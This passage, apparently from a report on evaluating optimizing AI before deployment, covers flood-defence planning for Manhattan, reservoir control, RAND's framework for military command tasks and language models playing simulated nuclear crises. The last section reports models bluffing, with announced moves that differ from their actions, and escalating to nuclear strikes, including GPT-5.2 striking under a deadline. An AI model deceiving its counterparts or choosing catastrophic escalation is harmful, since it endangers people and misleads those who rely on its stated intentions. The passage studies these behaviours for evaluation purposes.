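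Both methods reject modest emissions cuts if climate sensitivity is above 6°C, so someone who considers such a high sensitivity plausible has a strong reason to look for another policy, whichever method she prefers. The methods disagree about deep cuts at the best estimate of sensitivity only because one of them counts overspending as a failure. Better climate models would not resolve this disagreement, because it is about what people want from the policy. An AI regulator would likewise have to decide whether a system fails only when it does harm, or also when it does less good than an available alternative, before a single pass mark would be meaningful.

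## Flood protection for Manhattan: an optimizing system that coped with deep uncertainty

A flood with a one-in-100 chance of happening in any year would reach more than $50 billion of property in Manhattan. *A Flood Damage Allowance Framework for Coastal Protection With Deep Uncertainty* estimates that average annual flood losses there could grow from $0.1 billion to about $1.6 billion by 2070. After Hurricane Sandy in 2012, a team led by the architecture firm Bjarke Ingels Group proposed a chain of flood defences called the Big U. The proposal was one of the winners of a federal design competition, and builders have started on some sections. Nobody knows how high the walls will need to be in 2100, because that depends on carbon emissions and on how fast the ice sheets melt.

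When researchers at Princeton and Rutgers tested an optimizing AI on Manhattan's flood protection in simulation, it beat the usual planning methods, even when it started with wrong information about the climate. A cautious regulator might want to keep such a system away from this decision, so the result is strong evidence against a general ban on optimizing AI under deep uncertainty.

### A wall that grows with the sea

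Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement learning–based adaptive strategies for climate change adaptation*, used reinforcement learning to decide when to raise a seawall around Manhattan. Princeton University's *AI technique boosts climate change defenses* describes the simulation, which runs to 2100 with a decision every ten years. The system's state, the information it acts on, includes the sea-level rise observed so far. Its action is a change to the wall, and its reward is higher when the combined cost of defences and flood damage is lower. A $10 million wall with $50 million of flood damage therefore earns less reward than a $30 million wall with $15 million of damage.

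At each decision, the planner must consider roughly 80,000 scenarios of future sea-level rise and the possible responses to them. Over a very large number of simulated decisions, the system learns which responses keep the total cost down.

One rival was New York's current method, which is to build a wall for the historical 100-year flood plus projected sea level rise. Another was to raise the wall over time according to projections. PreventionWeb's summary of the study also lists dynamic programming, which finds the best sequence of decisions by working backwards from the end, and Bayesian methods, which revise probabilities as evidence comes in.

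| Reduction in expected cost | Moderate emissions | High emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Learned seawall plan, compared with conventional methods | 6–36% | 9–77% |
| Further reduction from adding other measures | 5% | 15% |

The other measures were accommodation, such as flood-proofing homes, and retreat, or moving people out. The best combined strategy was to retreat from the lowest land, accommodate floods on the land above it, and protect property on higher ground further inland.

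The learned plan was also better at limiting rare, very large losses, which may not be apparent from the expected cost. It lost less than the conventional methods when planners were wrong about the climate, which Princeton University says includes unexpected changes in global emissions.

The study has two limits that matter for a deployment gate. First, the alternatives that PreventionWeb lists are also optimizing methods, so the savings show the value of learning from observations but not whether a plan from RDM or info-gap theory would have done as well. Second, the simulation treated only the probabilities as deeply uncertain. It kept the model of flooding and the way of valuing outcomes fixed, although people can disagree about both.

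### Why it helps to watch the sea

In Golugula (2025), *The Most Cost-Effective Approaches to Protect Against Rising Seas Are Flexible, Adaptable*, Robert Kopp, one of the researchers, explains that planners who can act only once have to decide how much weight to give to a very high rise in sea level. If they give it too little, they risk huge damage, and if they give it too much, they waste money.

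An invented example shows how a second chance to act makes that weight less important. Costs are in billions of dollars, with regret in brackets.

| Plan | Sea rises slowly | Sea rises fast |
|---|---|---|
| Low wall, never raised | 4 (0) | 24 (16) |
| High wall now | 8 (4) | 8 (0) |
| Low wall, raised if the sea rises fast | 4 (0) | 9 (1) |

If the city can choose only between the first two plans, the high wall has the lower expected cost when the chance of a fast rise is above 20%. An expert who puts the chance at 10% and one who puts it at 70% will recommend different walls. If the city can add height to the low wall later, the high wall has the lower expected cost only when the chance is above 80%, so both experts will recommend the low wall. The city can then start building even though the experts still disagree about how likely a fast rise is.

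In a 2024 preprint of the Manhattan study, Feng and colleagues report that "preparing for the worst" is more beneficial when the strategy is adaptive. A planner who expects sea level to rise fast and turns out to be wrong can stop raising the wall and avoid further expense.

All this depends on getting a warning in time. Tide gauges measure sea level directly, the sea usually rises over decades, and engineers can add to an existing wall. In Penn State's *Coastal management model plays long game against rising tides*, Ashmita Bhattacharya, who built a similar planning model, calls such observations the "key" to adapting. If the city could learn about a fast rise only when it flooded, the third plan would cost more than the first.

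An agreed way of counting costs matters just as much. The city can use tide gauges to determine how fast the sea is rising, but not to decide whether to spend money on walls or schools.

### If the simulations leave out the real sea

*Optimal Design and Life-Long Adaptation of Civil Infrastructure under Climate Change* (Bhattacharya, Warn and colleagues, 2023) presents a small model of a coastal city inspired by Manhattan. Each year for 40 years, the planner sees one of 77 sea levels and one of 72 storm surge heights, and can build a lower dike, a higher dike or neither. With four possible combinations of dikes, there are 77 × 72 × 40 × 4 = 887,040 situations, and the model uses dynamic programming to find the best action in each.

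The optimized plan is to build the lower dike at once and add the higher one only if the sea rises unusually fast. The cheapest of four fixed plans cost about 12% more than the optimized plan. The probabilities came from 100 million simulated sea-level histories. These all used the same projections and assumptions about random variation, so more runs would not have added a kind of rise that the projections omit.

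In the published peer review file of *Optimal Life-Cycle Adaptation of Coastal Infrastructure under Climate Change*, one reviewer pointed out that not knowing which climate model is right does not fit a model in which the current sea level contains everything relevant about the future. In response, the researchers added a partially observable decision process, in which the planner sees the sea level but has to infer which emissions scenario the world is following. She gives each scenario a probability and revises these probabilities every year.

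Suppose she starts by giving moderate and high emissions a 50% probability each, and the sea-level rise she sees each decade is three times as likely under high emissions (these figures are invented). Her probability for high emissions rises to 75% after one decade, 90% after two and 96% after three. In the researchers' own runs, high sea-level rise gradually favoured the high-emissions scenario, low rise favoured the moderate one, and intermediate rise left the two about equally likely.

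In a further comparison, plans trained on each of the two scenarios behaved very similarly when the observed sea level was similar. This supports the Manhattan result. A planner who trains her system on the wrong scenario may lose little, as long as the system responds to the sea level it observes.

The reassurance covers only errors within the list of scenarios. If an ice sheet collapses and neither scenario includes this, the planner in the example will still become 96% sure of high emissions. She will prepare for the sea to rise faster than she first expected, but perhaps not as fast as it actually does. One reviewer similarly objected that the model assumes past variability in sea level will continue, even though the ice sheets may change rapidly.

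The reviewers also objected to the researchers' emphasis on guaranteed optimality. The guarantee is correct for the mathematical problem, but one reviewer called the wording potentially misleading, and another noted that a solution that is optimal for the modeled problem may be suboptimal for the true one. The abstract of *Optimal life-cycle adaptation of coastal infrastructure under climate change* now limits the guarantee to "the formulated optimization problem". Those running a deployment gate should likewise take any vendor's claim of optimality to cover only the problem as formulated.

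Another objection was that the comparison favoured the adaptive plan over the fixed one. Both may start with the same wall, but the fixed plan's cost is calculated as if officials would never add a second. Real officials would reconsider if the sea rose quickly, so the calculated cost is too high. Two reviewers made versions of this point, and one called the fixed plan a strawman compared with the methods in the literature, though perhaps not compared with actual practice. The objection applies less to the Manhattan study because some of the alternatives it compared also raised the wall over time.

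In the first version of the extended study, the adaptive plan beat even fixed plans by only a few percent of expected cost. The first reviewer, drawing on his own field, suggested that storms are already so unpredictable that many different plans have nearly the same expected cost, and that uncertainty about sea level barely changes this. The munitions planners had found something similar with their 196 good stockpiles. When the best plans have such similar expected costs, a city loses little by choosing one that is easier to revise or explain.

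Some of the model's simplifications made adaptation look less useful than it is. In the model, future planners learn only from the sea level, but real planners will probably have better climate models too. *Perspective on Regional Sea-level Change and Coastal Impacts* describes "learning scenarios", which estimate what people will know at a given date about further sea-level rise. A planner could use these to work out whether she is likely to learn much by waiting ten years.

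### One training future or fifty

Bartholomew and Kwakkel (2020), in *On considering robustness in the search phase of Robust Decision Making*, measured how much the choice of futures matters when a computer searches for plans. They used a version of Lempert and Collins's lake problem, in which a lake turns foul if a town's pollution passes a critical level. The town wants to earn money from farming and industry, keep peak pollution low, stay reliably below the critical level, and avoid abrupt changes in how much pollution it releases.

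The two researchers asked what happens if the search for plans, and not just the later RDM tests, uses more than one future. They compared three versions:

- optimizing for a single reference future;
- optimizing separately for that future and four others in which the first plans had failed;
- optimizing for robustness across 50 sampled futures together.

They then tested all the plans on the same 10,000 futures and calculated, for each goal, the share of futures in which each plan met the required standard. The scores below measure how good a range of combinations each set of plans offers across the four goals. Higher scores are better.

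| How the town sets its releases | One future | Five futures, separately | 50 futures, together |
|---|---|---|---|
| A schedule fixed at the start | 0.044 | 0.064 | 0.058 |
| A rule applied every ten years | 0.010 | 0.142 | 0.122 |
| A rule applied every year | 0.153 | 0.216 | 0.190 |

The middle row is the most relevant to Manhattan, where the system also made a decision every ten years. The rules in that row respond to the state of the lake, but those optimized for a single future scored very low. Adding four difficult futures to the optimization raised the score fourteenfold. The single future was favorable, since the lake cleared 42% of its pollution each year, near the top of the plausible range of 10% to 45%. Evidently, an adaptive rule can still be fragile if it is optimized only for favorable conditions.

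The five-future search produced far more plans than the 50-future search, which tends to raise the score of the set, so the table does not show that five futures are better than 50. Bartholomew and Kwakkel also pooled the ten-year plans and removed each one that another plan beat on at least one goal and matched or beat on the rest. All six plans from the 50-future search remained, compared with 26 of 113 from the five-future search and two of 48 from the single-future search.

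But with decisions every ten years, plans from the 50-future search earned the town more money and were more likely to ruin the lake than plans from the five-future search. The researchers think the sample of 50 happened to push the optimizer towards exploiting the lake. The five-future search produced more cautious plans because they had chosen its four extra futures for being difficult.

The more robust plans did worse in the friendly reference future. On a similar score for performance in that future, the ten-year plans got 0.348 from the single-future search, 0.303 from the five-future search and 0.25 from the 50-future search. The 50-future search also needed ten times as much computing as the five-future search. Bartholomew and Kwakkel generally prefer the five-future method as a compromise, but they warn that plans designed for one set of difficult futures may have a different weakness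 in others.

A reviewer of an AI system therefore learns more from how the developer chose the training futures than from how many there are. The 80,000 scenarios for Manhattan are far more than 50, but training on them prepares the system for an ice-sheet collapse only if some of them include one. A reviewer could ask the developer to find the futures in which the first version fails, add them to the training, and test the new version on futures that have not been used to train or test either version. Scenario discovery is designed to find the futures in which a system fails.

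### What caution costs in a reservoir

Designers can make an optimizer cautious by training it on harder futures or by changing how it treats probabilities. *InFlow* (Affognon, Ndiaye and colleagues, 2026) measures what the second method costs in a simulated reservoir that stores water for electricity. Each week the controller decides how much water to release, and costlier thermal power stations make up any shortfall. Demand is highest in the dry season, so if the controller releases water too early, the city may lack it when it needs it most.

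An ordinary optimizer minimizes the average future cost under its estimated probabilities, P. The cautious controller imagines an opponent who can replace P with worse probabilities, Q, but who pays a penalty for moving away from P. If v is the future cost, the controller minimizes

ρ(v) = max over Q of { average of v under Q − D(Q‖P)/γ }

where D measures how far Q is from P, and γ sets the degree of caution. At γ = 0, by convention, the controller is an ordinary optimizer. As γ rises, the penalty shrinks and the opponent can do more harm.

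For example, suppose there is a 20% chance of a dry week that would add 0.2 to future costs. With γ = 5, the controller acts as if the chance were about 40%. If the dry week would add nothing to future costs, it uses 20%. The controller still optimizes, but it is pessimistic only where an error in the probabilities would add a lot to future costs.

The researchers ran the controllers on 3,000 simulated histories of reservoir inflow, and again with the average dry-season inflow 40% lower than the controllers assumed. The table shows the change in yearly cost compared with the ordinary optimizer.

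| Caution | Average cost, normal conditions | Worst tenth of years, normal conditions | Average cost, drier conditions | Worst tenth of years, drier conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild (γ = 2) | +0.2% | −4.2% | −1.2% | −4.0% |
| Strong (γ = 5) | +4.6% | −11.2% | −0.4% | −11.5% |

Strong caution works like insurance. It raises the average cost by 4.6% if the model is right and adds no measurable cost if the dry season is much worse than expected. Either way, it lowers the cost of the worst years. Mild caution gives more than a third of the protection and adds almost nothing to the average cost. Similarly, in the DICE climate study, the first steps away from the optimal policy reduced average well-being only slightly.

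The 4.6% understates how much more customers would pay in an ordinary year, because the average includes the savings in bad years. The averages that Affognon and colleagues report imply that, outside each controller's worst tenth of years, strong caution raises costs by about 16% and mild caution by about 3%. A utility that answers to its customers every year may find strong caution hard to defend, even if it is sensible over several decades.

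Caution helps mainly before the drought, when the controller can still save water. Once the reservoir is nearly empty, a more pessimistic forecast changes little. Timely information helps about as much as caution. In a separate comparison, a controller that had to set each week's release before receiving that week's inflow data had average costs 5.8% higher than one that received the data first.

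The reservoir is synthetic, and its designers draw no conclusions for any real river, but an error in their simulator is a useful warning. An early version represented each range of inflows by its midpoint, a seemingly reasonable choice that overstated the annual water supply by 34%. The optimizer's progress figures could not have revealed the mistake. The researchers found it because they had also solved the problem with a second, independent method. A deployment gate could require a similar check on any simulator that a developer uses to train or test an AI system.

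### What the total cost leaves out

Even if a simulator predicts every flood correctly, the system that uses it can optimize the wrong objective. A system that minimizes property damage gets the same reward for saving one $3 million house as for saving ten $300,000 homes. The second reviewer of the coastal model asked why the researchers had discussed several stakeholders' objectives but optimized a single economic one.

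The choice affects who gets protection. A study of home buyouts and flood-proofing in New York, in the National Science Foundation's public access repository, found that ordinary cost-benefit analysis favours richer neighbourhoods. Giving more weight to losses by people on low incomes shifted the benefits towards poorer neighbourhoods. The size of the shift depended on a single number for how much more a dollar matters to a poor household than to a rich one. Higher values helped disadvantaged neighbourhoods more but reduced the total economic benefit. Optimization cannot determine which value is fair, although it can be run with any of them.

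In practice, residents do not leave such questions to engineers. Rasmussen, Kopp and colleagues (2021) conclude in *The political complexity of coastal flood risk reduction* that social conflict and politics are crucial in how large American flood defences are conceived, designed and built. Kopp and Michael Oppenheimer worked on both this study and the Manhattan one, so the Manhattan team almost certainly knew of the problem. Golugula notes that humans, not computers, will ultimately take the steps explored in the simulation.

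The further savings of 5% and 15% in the Manhattan study came from adding accommodation and retreat. Retreat can mean that officials encourage or compel people to leave their homes. Residents who are happy to let a program choose the height of a wall may object strongly if it chooses which streets to abandon, even if its estimate of the flood damage is correct. The same city could reasonably use an optimizer for the wall but not for retreat.

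### Tasks that suit an optimizer

The seawall task suits an optimizer because planners can measure the main source of danger, revise the decision before the danger arrives, and agree on what a bad result costs. For a one-off decision, such as where to put a storm barrier that cannot be moved, an optimizer might still help compare sites, but planners could not use later observations to correct a poor choice.

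People can check these features before deployment and can quantify the second. Suppose, with invented figures, that a city reviews its wall every ten years, needs five years to raise it, and keeps 40 centimetres of spare height. If the sea starts rising faster just after a review, the city may wait 15 years for a higher wall. The city is safe during that wait as long as the sea rises by less than about 2.7 centimetres a year. If the city reviews the wall every two years instead, the longest wait falls to seven years and the limit rises to about 5.7 centimetres a year.

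This limit is a simple form of info-gap robustness and does not require a probability of ice-sheet collapse. The city can ask glaciologists whether a faster rise is plausible. If it is, the city can add spare height, review the wall more often, or decide that a system that waits for tide-gauge readings is unsuitable.

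## Command and control: matching AI systems to military tasks

The software of a US air operations centre, where staff plan and direct air campaigns, has to meet more than 700 technical requirements. About 44% of them involve reasoning about information to reach a decision, according to *Exploring the Feasibility and Utility of Machine Learning-Assisted Command and Control* (Walsh, Menthe and colleagues, 2021). AI might therefore help with more than 300 requirements, far too many for analysts to simulate each one in hundreds of futures.

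The Air Force has good reasons to want the help. Its standard planning cycle takes 72 hours, which *Joint All-Domain Command and Control for Modern Warfare* (Lingel, Hagen and colleagues, 2020) describes as too slow for the digital world. In the 1991 Gulf War, 20% to 40% of flights changed between planning and execution. *AI for Military Decision-Making* (Probasco, Toner and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless advises armed forces to balance their enthusiasm for AI decision support with an understanding of its limits.

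Walsh and colleagues at RAND built a framework for screening tasks by their features. An analyst rates a task and an AI system, then checks whether the system has the capabilities the task calls for. The analyst needs interviews and documents but no simulator. The Air Force would then build and test only the systems that seem to fit.

### Rating the task and the system

The analyst rates ten characteristics of the task from 0 (absent) to 4 (present to a large extent), and a higher rating always means a harder task. For operational tempo, for example, 0 means that people have weeks to respond, 2 means hours and 4 means seconds. She then rates eight capabilities of the AI system on a similar scale:

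- computational efficiency: how well it copes with larger problems without needing much more time or memory;
- data efficiency: how little training data it needs;
- soundness: whether it gives only valid answers;
- optimality: how close its answers come to the best possible score;
- robustness: whether it gives reasonable answers, or fails gracefully, in unexpected circumstances;
- learning: whether it improves with training or experience;
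- explainability: whether an expert can understand why it gave an answer;
- assuredness: whether an expert can establish that it works as intended.

To link the two lists, Walsh and colleagues consulted 49 AI researchers: 20 from federally funded research centres, 12 from government laboratories, six from the armed forces, six from universities and five from companies. The experts rated how important each capability is for a task with each characteristic, scoring all 80 pairs from 1 to 9. They then saw one another's ratings and reasons, discussed them online, and could revise their own in a final round. The median rating was "extremely important" for 36 pairs.

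| Task characteristic | What a high rating means | Extremely important capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Operational tempo | People have little time to plan and act | Computational efficiency, soundness, robustness, assuredness |
| Rate of environment change | Experience soon goes out of date | Computational efficiency, data efficiency, robustness, learning |
| Problem complexity | There are many possible situations and actions | Computational efficiency, data efficiency, robustness, learning, explainability, assuredness |
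| Reducibility | The task does not split into separate parts | Assuredness |
| Data availability | Good data for training and testing are scarce | Data efficiency, robustness, learning, assuredness |
| Environmental clutter or noise | Other signals obscure the ones that matter | Robustness, learning, assuredness |
| Stochasticity of action outcomes | The same action can have different effects | Robustness, assuredness |
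| Clarity of goals | The value of each outcome is unclear | Robustness, learning, explainability |
| Incompleteness of information | Much about the situation or the enemy is hidden | Data efficiency, robustness, learning, explainability |
| Operational risks and benefits | A lot is at stake | Soundness, optimality, robustness, explainability, assuredness |

Robustness is extremely important for nine characteristics and optimality for only one. One expert said that optimality is "an essentially meaningless concept" if goals are not well defined. Others said that nobody can call a plan optimal when so much is unknown, or that a fast-moving task leaves no time to find the best plan. Yet of 30 programmes funded by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, 53% had at least one measure of optimality and 33% had at least one measure of robustness.

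Walsh and colleagues measured agreement by the spread of the ratings, and allowed a wider spread when the median was far from the middle of the scale. They counted a pair as disputed if

70th percentile − 30th percentile > 2.35 + 1.5 × |median − 5|

If the 30th percentile is 3, the median 5 and the 70th percentile 7, the spread of 4 exceeds the limit of 2.35, so the experts disagree. But with a median of 8 the limit rises to 6.85, and the panel would count as agreeing even with percentiles of 3 and 9. The test is therefore lenient for the pairs that the framework relies on. By this measure, the experts disputed eight pairs in the first round and three in the last. Only 25 of the 49 experts took part in the last round, so some of the disagreement may have disappeared because people dropped out.

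### A score that ranks the weaker chess player first

To score a system, the analyst multiplies the task's rating by the system's rating for each of the 36 pairs and adds up the results. In chess, only three characteristics have ratings above zero: tempo (3), complexity (2) and reducibility (3). Alpha-beta search, the method behind the best chess programs for about 50 years, scores 85. AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself, is the stronger player but scores 33, because experts cannot easily explain or verify its moves. If the analyst raises the rating for stakes from 0 to 4, as though winning were all that mattered, the scores rise to 149 and 61, and the gap widens.

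Anyone who only wanted to win at chess would choose AlphaZero. Walsh and colleagues answer that they designed the method for real-world tasks, where people also need to understand and check a system. That is reasonable, but it means a high score measures how well a system fits a list of desirable qualities and does not predict how well it will perform.

The scores also cannot be compared across tasks, because harder tasks have higher ratings and so give every system more points. A system with perfect ratings would score 108 on chess and 284 on air attack planning.

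### Games and real command tasks

Walsh and colleagues rated ten games and test environments from AI research, and ten command tasks, on ten characteristics. In the games, 30% of the ratings were above zero, compared with 93% in the command tasks. The typical game had two or three of the characteristics, and the typical command task had nine.

| Characteristic | Chess | StarCraft II | Air attack planning | Sensor management | Personnel recovery | Nuclear retargeting |
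|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tempo | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Rate of change | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Complexity | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Reducibility | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Data availability | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Noise | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Random outcomes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Clarity of goals | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Incomplete information | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
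| Stakes | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

Complexity is the same in all six columns, so it does not explain why command is harder than StarCraft, a video game in which players build and direct armies. The larger differences are in the stakes, the supply of data and how quickly conditions change. A chess program can play millions of practice games because the rules never change and can be simulated perfectly, whereas people planning rescues of missing aircrew have only dozens of past cases to learn from.

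Nuclear retargeting means replanning strikes to destroy an enemy's nuclear forces before the enemy can launch them. It has the highest total of the ten command tasks, at 27 out of 40.

These ratings are rough. Two researchers rated each game, but a single officer rated each command task, so nobody knows whether another officer would have agreed. Officers may also overrate the difficulty of their own jobs. Still, the average rating for scarce data is 0.2 in the games and 2.9 in the command tasks, a difference that seems too large for personal bias alone to explain.

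### Planning a day of air attacks

In air attack planning, staff assign aircraft and tankers to the next day's missions. The officer who rated the task rated it highest on scarce data and high stakes. When Walsh and colleagues studied the task, two shifts of planners worked for 24 hours on each plan, mostly by hand.

The researchers compared two programs on a problem with 20 aircraft, four tankers and 50 possible missions. One used a simple rule, scheduling missions in order of importance until the aircraft ran out. The other, an optimizer, searched for the plan with the highest total mission value. The simple rule came within 17% of the best possible value in two seconds. The optimizer overtook it after ten minutes and came within 2% after ten hours. It left out some important but resource-intensive missions to make room for others, and its tanker flights refuelled an average of 7.5 missions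 each, compared with 2.6 under the simple rule.

The simple rule scored 199 under the framework and the optimizer scored 176, mainly because the simple rule is faster. A hybrid, in which the optimizer starts from the simple rule's plan and improves it as time allows, scored 200. The hybrid makes good sense, but its one-point lead means little, because changing its explainability rating by one point would change its score by eight points.

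The optimizer did well on a problem that left out most of the task's real difficulties. Every aircraft was available all day, nothing happened at random, and each mission had a fixed value. In another run, the researchers penalized plans that combined aircraft from different bases, because communications might fail. The average number of bases per mission fell from 1.9 to 1.4, and the total value of the plan stayed the same. As with the 196 good stockpiles in munitions planning, a more robust plan was available with no loss of value, but nothing in the optimizer's objective favored it until the researchers added the penalty.

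### Identifying targets with a noisy sensor

The crew of a radar plane manages its sensors to find, track and identify other aircraft. This task is hard for AI because it is fast-paced, conditions change, the stakes are high, and weather and enemy jamming add noise to the signals.

Walsh and colleagues tested a much simpler version in a modified StarCraft II. A reinforcement learning agent flew an aircraft and had to identify two patrolling ground vehicles as friend or foe. Beyond a certain distance, the aircraft's sensor was right only half the time. The agent could earn up to ten points for tracking each vehicle.

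With a perfect sensor, the agent came close to the maximum of 20 after about 50 hours of training in game time. With a noisy sensor, it had not learned to track both vehicles after 200 hours. The researchers then added a module that used the sensor's known error rates to recommend where to fly. With the module, the agent learned to observe both vehicles, though more slowly than with a perfect sensor.

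The module relies on error rates measured in advance. The experiment used a single pattern of noise, so it could not show what would happen if an enemy found a new way to jam the sensor. Info-gap theory could help, as it did with the aircraft wing, by showing how far the error rates could drift from the measured ones before the agent lost a target.

### Recovering a missing aircrew

Personnel recovery got the maximum rating for scarce data, as well as high ratings for tempo, stakes and incomplete information. In the researchers' invented scenario, an aircrew has disappeared over an unfriendly country. The commander wants the crew back and, as a secondary aim, wants the plane's secret equipment secured or destroyed. The score for a plan is

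0.8 × (crew secured) + 0.2 × (equipment secured)

Too few past cases existed to train a system, so the researchers built a network from human judgment. Its numbers represent how strongly each condition or action makes another more or less likely, with 0.3 for a weak effect, 0.6 for a medium one and 0.9 for a strong one. A program then compared 30 feasible plans for the rescuers with 27 for the other country. It looked for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither side could gain by changing only its own. The framework scored human planners at 138 points alone and 192 with the program.

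The solution for the rescuers was a mixture of two plans. The first, with a weight of about one third, mobilizes recovery teams and then removes threats to the crew. The second, with the remaining two thirds, sends drones, makes contact with the crew, and then secures or destroys the equipment. The second plan never mobilizes the recovery teams, although the crew counts four times as much as the equipment. A commander would want to know whether this is a clever insight or the result of one badly judged number.

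The researchers mostly varied the resources available to each side, but in one variant they also removed the other country's influence from the network. The solution then became a single plan to mobilize recovery teams and resupply the crew, so the recommendation can change with the numbers in the network. Because the model is so small, an RDM analysis that varied all of these numbers should take little computation.

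### What the score leaves out

Unlike RDM and info-gap theory, the framework cannot show under what conditions a plan would fail or how much error the plan can tolerate, because it does not include a set of possible futures or a requirement that the system must meet. Its advantage is that people can use it before anyone has a model of the task.

Adding up points also lets strengths make up for a serious weakness. If the simple rule for air attack planning had a robustness rating of 0 instead of 2, meaning it could not cope with anything unexpected, it would lose only 32 of its 199 points. Under info-gap theory, strengths elsewhere cannot make up for a missed requirement.

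The framework is weakest on disagreement about goals, which one officer's rating cannot reveal. In personnel recovery, the officer rated the goals as perfectly clear, but the task being rated was to locate the crew and confirm their identity. The case study covered the whole rescue, in which someone had to decide how much the equipment mattered compared with the crew. Walsh and colleagues call the outcomes of such rescues subjective. The Air Force could partly fix this by having several people with different responsibilities rate each task and treating a wide spread in their ratings as a warning.

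### Which ratings have aged

The ratings of particular AI methods are now mainly of historical interest. Walsh and colleagues rated ten systems, none of which was a large language model. The four that learn averaged 0.8 for data efficiency and zero for assuredness, while the six that do not learn averaged 3.7 and 3.3.

The low rating for data efficiency is now the most outdated. A language model needs an enormous amount of data once, but it can then attempt an unfamiliar task from a description and a few examples, whereas AlphaZero had to train again for every new game. The assessment of chess has changed too. AlphaZero had recently overtaken Stockfish, the best alpha-beta program, but Stockfish soon regained the lead by adding a small neural network to its search. This supports the framework's advice to combine methods.

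Assuredness is still a problem. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo on military uses of frontier AI, recommends reliability research and procurement standards for such systems. Language models can explain their answers, but the explanation may not match how the model reached the answer, so an analyst should hesitate to rate them highly for explainability.

Two of the framework's researchers, Lance Menthe and Edward Geist, have since worked on broader questions. *Improving Sense-Making with Artificial Intelligence* (Warren, Menthe and colleagues, 2025) studies the data, technologies, processes and policies the Air Force will need over the next decade. Geist worked with Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026) on how AI could reshape warfare, including whether command should be centralized. The 2021 task ratings remain more useful than the system ratings, because better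 software can make the system ratings outdated but does not make missing aircrews more common or wars less dangerous.

### Choosing which tasks to test

An air force could use expert ratings to help decide where to spend money on simulation, but the result depends heavily on the rule it uses to pick tasks. If it can afford to study three of the ten command tasks, it might pick those with the highest total ratings, which are nuclear retargeting, the Army's preparation of intelligence about a battlefield, and the planning process used by Army command staffs. Or it might pick the tasks with a stakes rating of at least 3 and a rating of 4 on some other characteristic. It would then study nuclear retargeting again, but the other two tasks would be personnel recovery and planning by small Army units.

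The second rule seems better because one extreme difficulty can make a system fail, and a total can hide that difficulty. Neither rule is good enough to clear a task for AI without further tests. The air force could check its screen by also testing a random sample of the tasks that the screen passed over, then estimating the screen's coverage and density, as in scenario discovery.

Some tasks will be hard to test for the same reason that the screen flags them. Personnel recovery is rated 4 for scarce data partly because it has no good simulator, and a full RDM study needs one. For such tasks, the air force can start with a rough model built from expert judgment, like the rescue network, and use it to look for ways the system could fail. Finding no failures in the rough model is only weak evidence of safety, since the experts may have left something out.

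## Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Of the ten command tasks that officers rated, nuclear retargeting had the highest total difficulty. Nobody can test an AI system in a real nuclear crisis, so researchers have put language models in charge of countries in simulated ones. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) note in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Leaders of those seven states may still read assessments and lists of options that a language model helped to write.

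A language model can act much like an optimizing AI when given a goal, a set of actions and a way to win. How closely it does so seems to depend on the situation.

### Twenty-one games

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of different models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

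Three of the seven scenarios had no time limit other than a maximum of 40 turns. One of these was a dispute watched by nervous allies, and the other two were contests between a rising and a declining power. The remaining four, which had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, were a race for minerals, a standoff over a territory, a feared first strike and a plot to overthrow the government.

Both sides moved at the same time. In each turn, a model

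1. assessed the situation, its opponent's credibility and its own judgment;
2. forecast the opponent's next action;
3. announced what it intended to do, and privately chose what it would actually do.

A model's announcement did not have to match its action, so Payne could measure bluffing. Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time at low levels of conflict. At higher levels, its actions went further than announced 60% to 70% of the time. Gemini's actions matched its announcements only half the time overall.

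The models chose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. Payne gave each action a number, which the models did not see. A full conventional assault was 80, announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration was 125, a limited nuclear strike was 450, a threat to destroy major cities was 850 and strategic nuclear war was 1,000. The side with the higher number generally gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game.

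At least one side reached 450 or higher in 95% of the games, and 850 or higher in 76%. Three games ended in strategic nuclear war. No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list, even when losing.

A threat against cities ranks above a limited strike, so a game could be among the 95% even if no nuclear weapon went off. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a commentary on the study, criticises the way Payne simulated accidents. Any action at 125 or above had a 5% to 15% chance of going wrong, and an accident always raised the action by one to three steps. Two of the three strategic nuclear wars happened this way, after GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme action. Only Gemini chose strategic nuclear war deliberately.

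According to the commentary, even the most aggressive model chose actions of 450 or above at most 11% of the time. That is a fair correction to headlines about bloodthirsty machines, but it is not very reassuring, because even one launch could be catastrophic.

### What changed under a deadline

The table leaves out the games that models played against themselves.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Average action without a deadline | Average action with a deadline |
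|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 187 | 198 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 78 | 200 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 183 | 180 |

Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 held back and lost. Its reasoning often described its position as getting worse but gave priority to avoiding nuclear escalation. With a deadline, it reached 450 or higher in every game. When it was behind on the last turn of one race for minerals, it wrote that there was "no future turn to recover", made a limited nuclear strike and won.

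Payne suspects that GPT-5.2's restraint came from training in which people rate a model's answers, and that this training raised the threshold for escalation without ruling escalation out. He cannot check this from outside OpenAI. The model kept some restraint under pressure, describing its largest deliberate campaign as strictly limited to military targets.

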